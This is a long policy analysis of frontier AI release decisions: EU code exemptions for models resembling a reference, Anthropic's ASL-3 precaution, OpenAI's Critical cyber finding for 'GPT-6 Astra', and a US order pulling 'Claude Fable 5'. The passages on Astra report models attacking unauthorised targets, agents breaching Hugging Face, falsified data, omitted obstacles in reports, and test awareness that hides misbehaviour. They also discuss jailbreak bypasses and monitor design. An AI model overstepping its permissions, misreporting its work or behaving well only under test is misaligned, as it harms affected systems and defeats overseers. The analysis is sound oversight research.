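| Duty | Normal requirement | When the exemption applies |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release (Appendix 3.5) | Qualified independent evaluators test the model | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
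| Outside access after release (Measure 3.5) | Independent evaluators get free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Regular reports (Measure 7.6) | The developer updates its report on its most capable models at least every six months | Only if the model qualifies on every identified risk |
| Publication (Measure 10.2) | The developer publishes a summary of its report where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk | If the model qualifies; the code does not say on how many risks |

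A developer also need not publish a summary of its safety framework if all its models qualify. The last row of the table leaves room for a developer to argue that a model that qualifies on only one risk needs no public summary at all. That reading would be strained, because the code calls for interpretation in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

The exemption from outside testing probably saves the most time. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a proper search for evaluators, and describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Done in sequence, the two steps take eight weeks, which is a long time for a developer that releases a model every few months.

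The developer still has to identify the risks, decide whether they are acceptable, maintain its safeguards and report serious incidents. It must also explain to the AI Office how the reference model and the new model meet each condition. It is unclear whether the developer can do less testing of its own. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, allows "lighter-touch evaluations" of models that qualify. The code mentions "reduced" parts of the assessment but does not expressly exempt these models from the developer's own evaluations. METR also warns that its template may not fully follow the code.

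The exemption from outside testing is also the hardest to justify. A model qualifies partly because its developer knows of no important difference from the reference model, and the developer can then skip the tests most likely to find one. There may be little independent checking inside the company either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored seven of twelve companies at zero on the involvement of internal auditors. The exemption does leave scarce outside evaluators more time for models with new abilities. A compromise would be for outsiders to check a random sample of the models that qualify.

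The code also exempts a developer from protecting a model against theft if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The downloadable model can belong to a rival and need not be a safe reference model. This exemption makes sense because a thief could simply download the more capable model instead. It does not extend to safeguards against misuse.

### A matching model with a new tool

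Suppose a developer has fully assessed Heron, an invented model that answers questions and writes code in a chat window. Its successor, Heron Agent, matches Heron's score on every benchmark but can also operate a computer connected to the internet.

At first sight, Heron Agent passes the benchmark test. The code requires developers to test a model with the tools they expect it to have in use, so the developer should have run the benchmarks with computer access enabled, which might have raised some scores. But if the benchmarks are mostly factual questions about security, computer access may make no difference to the scores.

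Heron Agent should still fail the other two tests for cyberattacks. The scenario is materially different, because a criminal who used Heron had to carry out the attack himself, whereas Heron Agent could search thousands of systems for weaknesses unattended. The tool is also a known change in the model's affordances, and the code lists access to tools among the sources of systemic risk. The developer would have to consider the other risks separately. For biological weapons, for instance, it would ask whether Heron Agent could now order materials or run specialised software.

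The tool lets Heron act repeatedly without anyone watching, which removes a limit on how much harm it could do, since it previously needed a person at each step. The developer might argue that the tool only saves people a step, because they were already copying Heron's code and running it on their own computers. That argument is poor here, though it could be a good one for a tool that does arithmetic. But the developer is the first to judge whether it holds, and the AI Office may only see that judgment when the model goes on sale.

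The developer could not avoid the rules by calling Heron Agent an update to Heron. Where the code compares models, "model" means a single version, and giving a model different tools makes it a different version. If a new tool materially undermines the developer's case that the risk is acceptable, the developer must repeat the full assessment before it offers the tool to customers. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model too flattering, shows why a rule for updates is useful, though it is less certain that flattery would count as a systemic risk.

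The focus on single versions also matters for safeguards, because some developers give vetted customers a version that refuses fewer requests. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that such trusted-access programmes receive less consistent attention in biological evaluations than ordinary releases. A developer that compares the public version of a new model with its reference should not apply the result to a version with weaker safeguards.

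### Whether chains can form

If Heron Agent had qualified as similarly safe, the developer might have been able to use it as the reference for the next model. The code does not address this directly, and its wording supports two readings.

On the strict reading, a model released after 10 July 2025 with exemptions from the full assessment could not be a reference, because it must have completed that assessment to qualify. The rules on references that lose their status refer to completing "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the assessment, which implies that a model with exemptions has not completed it.

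On the permissive reading, the exemptions are part of the full assessment. Developers must complete that assessment before placing any model on the market, and the code makes no general exception for models that resemble a reference. A developer could therefore say that it had done everything the code required for a model, even without outside testing.

The strict reading is better supported. It gives the words "previously exempted" their natural meaning, and it fits the code's instruction to interpret its rules by their purpose. It also limits risk creep, because the developer would have to compare every new model with a fully assessed one.

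The conditions apply to each risk separately, so a model might still become a reference for some risks. If outsiders had tested Heron Agent for cyberattack risk, but it relied on Heron as its reference for manipulation risk, then on the strict reading it could be a reference only for cyberattack risk.

### Models older than the code

Any model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 meets the first condition for a reference model, even if it never had a full assessment under the code. The code sets no minimum time in use, so a model released the day before meets the condition just as one with two years of use does. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI launched in April 2025 without a system card, also meets it.

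The reason for this was practical. No model could have completed the code's assessment before the code existed, so requiring it would have left developers with no references at first. But as with medical devices sold before 1976, being on the market before the rules existed does not show that a product is safe. The other two conditions help only if the developer has examined the old model closely enough to notice a problem. According to the encyclopedia article, the exemption from outside testing requires a reference that has "already been shown to comply with the Code", which would be a safer rule than the actual one.

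The AI Office may also have little leverage over the old models for now. Particle.news' *EU AI Act Transparency Rules for ChatGPT and Gemini Take Effect* reports that the office cannot fine developers over existing models until August 2027.

However, the benchmark test makes old references less useful over time. The most capable models of late 2026 would score far above a model from early 2025 and so fail the test, while small, cheap models are the most likely to qualify. Developers must use benchmarks hard enough to separate the new model from the reference, because two models that get nearly every question right on an old benchmark may still differ widely in capability.

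### When a reference loses its status

A reference model presumably loses its status when it stops meeting one of the conditions, for example if an incident gives its developer reason to think the risk is unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference for each model that relied on the old one. Otherwise, it must complete the parts of the assessment that it skipped for those models.

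This is stricter than the American rule that lets manufacturers keep citing many recalled devices. But six months is long enough for a developer to replace a model before having to finish assessing it. By contrast, a developer must make an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

If the developer can no longer consider the risk acceptable, it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, without waiting for the six months to end. An incident or near miss involving a reference can also oblige the developer to reassess the newer model within a "reasonable" time, which could be much shorter than six months. The six months are best understood as the maximum time for completing the missing work when nothing suggests that the newer model itself is dangerous.

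Finding another reference is more troubling. Suppose Heron loses its status because criminals have found a way round its filter. If the developer's other models use the same filter, replacing Heron with one of them would leave the weakness in place. The developer should first find out why the reference failed and check whether the newer model has the same fault.

### Use of the route so far

No company appears to have said publicly that it has used a safe reference model to reduce its work under the code. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) describes the company's testing, outside experts and safety frameworks, but not this route. The account of risk assessment in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does not describe it either. The framework commits the company to running a set of evaluations on every covered model before deployment.

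Companies may nonetheless be using the route with little public evidence of it, because they explain their comparisons in confidential reports to the AI Office, and a model that qualifies may not need a public summary. Outsiders could therefore learn less about releases that rely heavily on precedent than about other releases. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office has launched a secure whistleblower tool, which staff can use to report that a comparison left out an important difference.

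The AI Office does not appear to have published any guidance on Appendix 2, which contains these rules, but it has dealt with related subjects. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop report on who is qualified and independent enough to do the outside testing that the appendix can waive. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, is a legal study of the code's rules on who within a company is responsible for risk. It interprets those rules by their wording, context and purpose, and turns them into a checklist. A similar study of Appendix 2 could settle whether chains are allowed and how wide the safety margin should be.

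Until then, each developer applies its own interpretation. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers partly set the criteria the Office enforces, and that they need not disclose that they made a choice about matters such as when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. For reference models, the entries could include which model the developer chose, which others it considered, and how large a difference in scores it would ignore.

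## Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra: releases without a close precedent

A reference model is useful only if the new model resembles it. In May 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did better on tests related to biological weapons than any model the company had released before. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could break into well-defended software without human help. Both companies still compared the new model with its predecessor, but this time the comparison gave them a reason to worry.

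### Claude Opus 4 and the biological-weapons threshold

Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Before Opus 4, it had released every model under ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and guarding its weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 adds defences against sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic required ASL-3 for models that reached its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

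Anthropic used a preliminary check to decide whether a model needed comprehensive testing, which a fourfold gain or six months of improvements would trigger. Under a separate rule, the company had to apply the higher level of protections by default, unless it had determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold for ASL-2 protections to be sufficient. But it had improved on some tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon, and Anthropic expected later models to come near the threshold or cross it. After that launch, the company therefore decided to prepare stronger protections for its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet established that the model needed them.

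Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of these tasks, including those about acquiring a virus, and it was better at using tools through a long piece of work. Its behaviour also worried experts who tried to get dangerous help from it, and some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested". Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic launched alongside Opus 4, improved more modestly and did not approach the threshold. Anthropic followed the precedent of Sonnet 3.7 and released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, but it could not follow that precedent for Opus 4.

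Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it never found that the model had done so, and it said it might remove the new protections if further tests cleared the model. It described the decision as one allowed by its policy, which let it apply a higher standard than it was sure a model needed. Under its own default rule, however, the step appears to have been compulsory, because the company had not shown that Opus 4 was sufficiently far below the threshold. The distinction matters for later models because a company would have to change its rules to stop taking a compulsory precaution, but not a voluntary one.

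Anthropic's default rule was to treat a dangerous ability as present until it had evidence of its absence, which is the opposite of the closed-world assumption. This makes sense when wrongly assuming the ability is absent would do far more harm than wrongly assuming it is present. Suppose unnecessary safeguards do 1 unit of harm, and releasing a dangerous model without them does 1,000. If the safeguards work, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 1,000. The company doesn't need to know whether that chance is 5% or 50%, so it can act before the slow tests are finished.

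The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read a conversation as it happens and block a narrow range of harmful answers. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably defeat a model's safeguards, because making a biological weapon would take help with many steps over a long period. It also put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, which makes the weights hard to steal unnoticed because they are a very large file.

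Before launching Opus 4, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways past its classifiers while they were running on Sonnet 3.7. The older model was a poor guide to what Opus 4 could do, but a reasonable one for testing the safeguards. The results apply only partly to Opus 4, because a more capable model may give harmful help in forms new to the classifiers. Anthropic continued the rewards programme with Opus 4.

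Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution, but it still had to determine that the model did not need ASL-4. If a company can't rule out the need for protections it has not yet built, it can't apply them as a precaution. This difficulty contributed to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to withdraw its commitment to pause.

### The Critical finding for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reserves its "Critical" level for abilities that open a new route to severe harm, so the first model to reach it has no close precedent almost by definition. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

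- without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks;
- given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, was one level lower, at "High". It could find flaws and pieces of an attack, but OpenAI reported that it could not complete an attack on a well-defended target by itself.

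On 7 August 2026, after a few days of evaluations, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the "High" level in biology, and that it was "applying the same principle here". This precedent concerned how to handle a new danger, so OpenAI could follow it without arguing that Astra resembled any earlier model.

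Anthropic had gone only as far as "cannot rule out", but by 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. One piece of evidence was Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into attacks. OpenAI thought this score might be inflated because Astra could have seen the flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra's success rate on this version was 31.5%, and it also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

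Other tests, including two by the security company Irregular, put Astra well ahead of its predecessor:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking software inspired by OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Working out how programs function without their source code, in four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Irregular's attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
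| Irregular's long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The most direct evidence came from laboratory tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and common research tools, and let it direct up to 64 subordinate agents, but did not share their ideas. After 29 hours it had broken through the protections of a widely used browser. The experts found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the defences in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found, within 12 hours, a way to turn an ordinary user's account on a well-defended operating system into full control of the machine.

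Irregular's findings were more mixed. Astra found severe, previously unknown flaws, including one that exposed the data in a popular cloud database, but it did not succeed against any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's reported successes covered one browser and one operating system, whereas the first condition refers to "many" systems. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have cited these facts. OpenAI took the stricter view, with good reason, because a model may be able to do more than it does in a test.

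### What OpenAI required instead of a precedent

After this finding, OpenAI could not justify releasing Astra by saying it was no more capable than a model already on sale. Under its framework, OpenAI had to show that safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, both during development and after release. It considered two ways such harm could happen: a criminal could use Astra to attack important systems, or Astra could attack them without anyone's permission.

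OpenAI had recently experienced the second danger. That summer, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks and did not restart one large training run until 28 August. It also began to monitor all of Astra's tool use inside the company. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

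To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. It refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison overstates Astra's improvement, because the attackers had designed those prompts to defeat earlier models. Tests by four outside firms provide better evidence. The firms attacked the model and its safeguards together, with more information than a customer would have, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that helped develop attacks, and the company then added defences against them.

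OpenAI also restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, at first to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged this would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own vulnerabilities. For example, defenders often need to prove that attackers could exploit a flaw before they decide how urgently to fix it. According to the system card, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with ordinary access and 92% in Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders.

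OpenAI still compared Astra with an earlier model in one part of its argument. It said that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security and safety restrictions, and that this made the company confident about releasing Astra. In one test, evaluators set very hard hacking tasks and placed nearby a vulnerable server that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum effort and without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the server in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with each model, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol.

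These are large improvements, but GPT-5.6 Sol set a low standard. A lower rate of misbehaviour also does not guarantee lower risk when the new model can do more damage. If Astra oversteps half as often as its predecessor but causes ten times as much harm when it does, the expected harm is five times as great.

### Tests that the model recognises

Comparing two models' behaviour is also unreliable if one is better at recognising tests. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same level of effort. Because of this awareness, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial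 evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a launch-day summary, called Astra "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and did not mention evaluation awareness. Six days later, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of limitations to say that an absence of failures in its tests did not establish that Astra was reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider the results together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

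The problem returned in November, when OpenAI could compare GPT-6.2 Astra with a predecessor at the same Critical level. The two models had similar results on most alignment tests, particularly tests of agentic work, but GPT-6.2 Astra showed more evaluation awareness and was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work.

Mowshowitz considered the first Astra fairly misaligned, so he did not think matching it was a great achievement. He takes steady scores as a sign of decline, because tests become more misleading and the challenge grows. He argued that the first Astra sometimes recognised tests without mentioning it. Since GPT-6.2 Astra shows even more awareness, he thinks people should assume that future versions will always know when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course.

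A simple model shows how this could happen. Let m be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it does not suspect a test, and r the share of tests that it recognises. If it always behaves well in the tests it recognises, the measured rate of misbehaviour is

s = m × (1 − r)

| | Misbehaviour when it suspects nothing (m) | Tests it recognises (r) | Measured misbehaviour (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1% | 20% | 0.8% |
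| Newer model | 2% | 60% | 0.8% |

These numbers are invented. The newer model misbehaves twice as often in ordinary use, but both models get the same score. Running more tests of the same kind would only measure the 0.8% more precisely.

An evaluator who knew r could correct for it by dividing the score by 1 − r. In practice, evaluators count the cases in which a model's written reasoning mentions a test. A model can recognise a test without writing this down, so the count is more like a minimum.

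OpenAI's figures for the first Astra supply part of an answer to Mowshowitz. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test 9.6% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.8%. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. The formula gives a similar result. Suppose that the two models were in fact equally prone to misbehave, and that GPT-5.6 Sol recognised only the 2.8% of tasks that its reasoning revealed. To get 34 flags against 73, Astra would have had to recognise

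1 − (34/73) × (1 − 0.028) ≈ 0.55

or 55% of the tasks, nearly six times the share in which it showed awareness. Recognition that Astra put into words cannot account for its better results on these tasks.

Astra could still have recognized the replays as tests without saying so, and this could have affected the results. In Apollo's tests, Astra showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at maximum effort, so a figure of 55% is not absurd, although Apollo designed its scenarios to look for deception and sabotage, while OpenAI's replays came from real work. The replays were fairly convincing. When OpenAI asked another model to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

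Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges that seemed to have internet access by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge, for example by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly believed this, the results are weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. But the Institute noted that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they overstepped, so a model that attacks only when it believes the setting is simulated could still attack real targets.

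Mowshowitz is therefore right that equal scores can hide a decline, but the scores do not show that one has happened. His point about the growing challenge does not depend on test recognition, because if GPT-6.2 Astra misbehaves exactly as often as its predecessor and can do more damage, the risk has risen. A developer could check for a decline in behaviour by comparing each model's test results with what its monitors find in ordinary use. If the new model misbehaves much more often in use than in tests, and the old one did not, the equal scores were misleading. The developer can make this comparison only after releasing the model or using it internally, and it will not reveal misbehaviour that the monitors fail to detect.

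### Whether a first release supports the next one

The safeguards and experience a developer gains from a first release at a new level make the next release easier. OpenAI did not have to reinvent its monitoring of Astra for GPT-6.2. But developers do have to rebuild some safeguards. One of OpenAI's systems detects patterns in a model's internal activity that suggest it is about to produce harmful content. Because these patterns differ between models, OpenAI trains and tunes the system separately for each one.

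The shared label "Critical" is weaker support. Critical is OpenAI's highest level and has no upper limit, so it covers both a model that barely reaches the threshold and one that is far more dangerous. Some tests also fail to distinguish such models. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest effort that OpenAI tried, so a more capable successor could not score higher. To show that the next model adds little risk, a developer needs tests that the last model often failed, such as the attacks on OpenAI-style software, where Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets.

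GPT-6.2 Astra differed too much from its predecessor for the earlier release decision to settle the new one. It had reached the "High" level for AI self-improvement. It was also less resistant to jailbreaks, so OpenAI made it refuse more high-risk requests. About eleven weeks of public use of the first Astra added some evidence, subject to the usual limits of a safe record, but none about GPT-6.2's new abilities.

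Comparison with earlier models works better for models below the frontier. Later in September, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, under the safeguards it had used for their GPT-5.6 counterparts. It ran no separate tests for the Critical level in biology on Luna, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the High level. This is close to a proper a fortiori argument, since GPT-5.6 Sol had scored below the Critical thresholds.

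OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Sol showed no clear improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol in cybersecurity. Its best success rate on ExploitGym was 22.1%, compared with 30.3% for the older model. But the older model needed far more computation to reach that rate, and GPT-6 Sol did better when both used similar amounts. The best rates matter more for assessing the risk from well-funded attackers, while the results at similar computation matter more for attackers on small budgets.

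A familiar model can also need new tests when people use it in a new way. On 29 September OpenAI launched dots, agents that run on Astra and keep working on a person's behalf across email, messages and other services. OpenAI supplemented Astra's existing results with new evaluations. In one, a dot had to complete a series of related tasks while what it was allowed to do changed, often without an explicit announcement. OpenAI saw no severe violations. But when it raised the number of tasks between the first and the last from five to ten, the share of runs in which the dot moderately exceeded its instructions rose from 8.6% to 19.7%, an increase that tests using one task at a time could not have revealed.

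## Claude Fable 5: withdrawn under a US order and restored

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves which safeguards Opus 4 and Astra needed. In June 2026 the US government overrode such a decision by Anthropic. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Commerce Department order led the company to take the model offline. Anthropic defended the release by comparing Fable 5 with models already on sale. Officials gave several reasons for the order but did not fully explain them, so later developers have little guidance.

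### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive work. Fable 5 is the public version, with safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking requests.

On Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past some of those safeguards. At least five other companies also called. The next day, according to a source at Anthropic, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. That evening it received a directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it disabled both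 models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on advanced AI |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | Commerce lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI starts a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
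| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### The executive order of 2 June

Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the order Trump signed a week before the release closely followed a draft he had postponed in May. The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary access framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them.

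Officials were still designing both when Anthropic released Fable 5, so the company had no procedure to follow under the order. It did work with the government on testing. Tom's Hardware reported that by May every major American developer had agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, traces the directive to a 2018 statute on emerging technologies and a regulation on exports to foreign military intelligence. The executive order was not the directive's legal basis. A White House official later cited the order as barring any mandatory licence for AI models, but its text is narrower. Nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a licensing requirement, but another clause leaves agencies' existing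 legal powers intact. An agency can therefore still restrict a model under another law, as Commerce did.

### The government's reasons

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic gave one ground for the order, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

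David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, gave a fuller account the next day. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had reported the bypass, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks wrote that the government then acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Anthropic had described the bypass as minor, but Sacks disagreed because he believed it gave people access to a cyberweapon. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) also relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group of using Mythos. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this in the talks about the bypass.

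Unnamed officials and people close to them put more weight on Anthropic's conduct. One told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had taken the report seriously. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) also blames personality clashes and describes the order as a "blunt instrument" that officials used in haste.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), he said that other departments had not reviewed the order first and that letters of this kind did not require such a review.

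There is a reasonable case for acting first and investigating afterwards. Officials had a warning from a major cloud company about a model that Anthropic considered exceptionally good at hacking, and they could lift the restriction later. Anthropic had reasoned similarly in 2025, when it gave Opus 4 stronger protections because it could not rule out a dangerous ability. But Opus 4 remained available, whereas the order also took Fable 5 away from people using it to defend their systems.

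### Anthropic's three arguments

Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) on the day of the order. It argued that other models could do what the report showed, that safeguards made Fable 5 about as risky as models already in use, and that the government's standard would stop new releases if it applied to everyone. These arguments involve two of the three uses of a past release. In the first two, earlier models serve as evidence, and the third is an appeal to fairness.

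At first Anthropic named only GPT-5.5 as another model with the abilities described in the report. By 30 June it had tested others, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the same flaws as Fable 5. For one flaw, Fable 5 had also written code to show how someone could exploit it. All eight other models tested on this task could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's least capable models.

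This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

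However, two models can perform equally well in one demonstration and still differ in overall ability. Suppose a test contains 100 flaws, ten of them easy. A weak model finds the ten easy ones, and a strong model finds those ten and 50 others. If a report covers only three of the easy flaws, both models score three out of three. Anthropic described the difference between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 as large, but officials can learn almost nothing about it from a task that Haiku 4.5 can also do.

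The key question was whether the bypass would also work on harder requests. Anthropic said the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. The best way to check would be to try the bypass on flaws that the underlying model can find and GPT-5.5 cannot, then count how often it succeeds. Finding more models that can pass the easy test would not help.

In its argument about safeguards, Anthropic accepts that Fable 5's underlying model is more capable than GPT-5.5 and relies on better protection to offset the added risk. If a successful attacker could do ten times as much harm with Fable 5 as with GPT-5.5, attackers would have to succeed a tenth as often for the risks to be equal.

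Anthropic had some evidence for this. People inside and outside the company, including the US and UK governments, had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. By contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute found one for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to the think tank CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). Anthropic had also set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, so a narrow bypass might unlock only harmless requests. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

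None of this establishes that the safeguards improved enough to offset the model's greater danger. CNAS notes that, by Anthropic's own account, the UK institute got past Fable 5's safeguards within hours in single exchanges and within days in longer agentic work. Anthropic also expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's comparison with deployed models would then no longer hold, even if those models had not changed.

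The fairness argument resembles Schauer's test of whether a judge would accept the same result in every similar case. The argument does not address how dangerous Fable 5 was, and it depends on the government's standard. If any narrow bypass requires a recall, Anthropic is right that no developer could keep a new model on sale, since all known safeguards have such weaknesses. But an official told Axios that other models did not count as threats because they fell below the bar Mythos had set. Sacks's account suggests a further limit on that standard, that a developer could keep its model online by fixing the bypass.

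Even that narrower standard could make a model unavailable much of the time. Fable 5 was offline for about 19 days. If a similar report arrived after every 30 days of service and took as long to resolve, the model would be offline for 19 of every 49 days, or 39% of the time. That share would depend largely on how quickly developers and officials could agree on a fix.

Anthropic could have argued from authority but did not. A source close to the company told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection, and another told Reuters that the government had approved the launch. But taking part in voluntary testing does not commit officials to leaving a model alone, and Amazon's report gave them new information.

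### Learning from a decision without published reasons

Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June, so outsiders could read the order. They still could not tell which consideration had decided the matter. The letter did not explain what the models would enable foreign military intelligence to do, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. The accounts from officials and unnamed sources would each teach the next developer something different:

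| Possible reason for the order | Lesson for the next developer |
|---|---|
| Foreign military intelligence might use the models | Control who can use a model with such abilities, however good its safeguards |
| A bypass worked | Fix or withdraw a model as soon as a credible partner reports one |
| A China-linked group might have reached Mythos | Guard access to the least protected version |
| Anthropic did not take the warning seriously enough | Respond quickly when officials call |

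Under the reason model of precedent, the stated reason determines how far a decision reaches, so applying this one requires choosing a row of the table. The a fortiori test doesn't require a reason, but it does require a full list of the facts on each side. Commerce does not appear to have published the evaluation that Kessler mentioned. Without it, outsiders can say little more than that a model just like Fable 5, with the same bypass and the same dispute between company and government, might receive the same order.

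The reversal was a second decision about the same model. Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic trained a new classifier, promised the government earlier access to its models and repaired its relations with officials. If only one of these things had happened, it would probably explain the different result, but with all three it is hard to tell which mattered most. In his statement withdrawing the controls, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick refers to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models but does not rank these changes.

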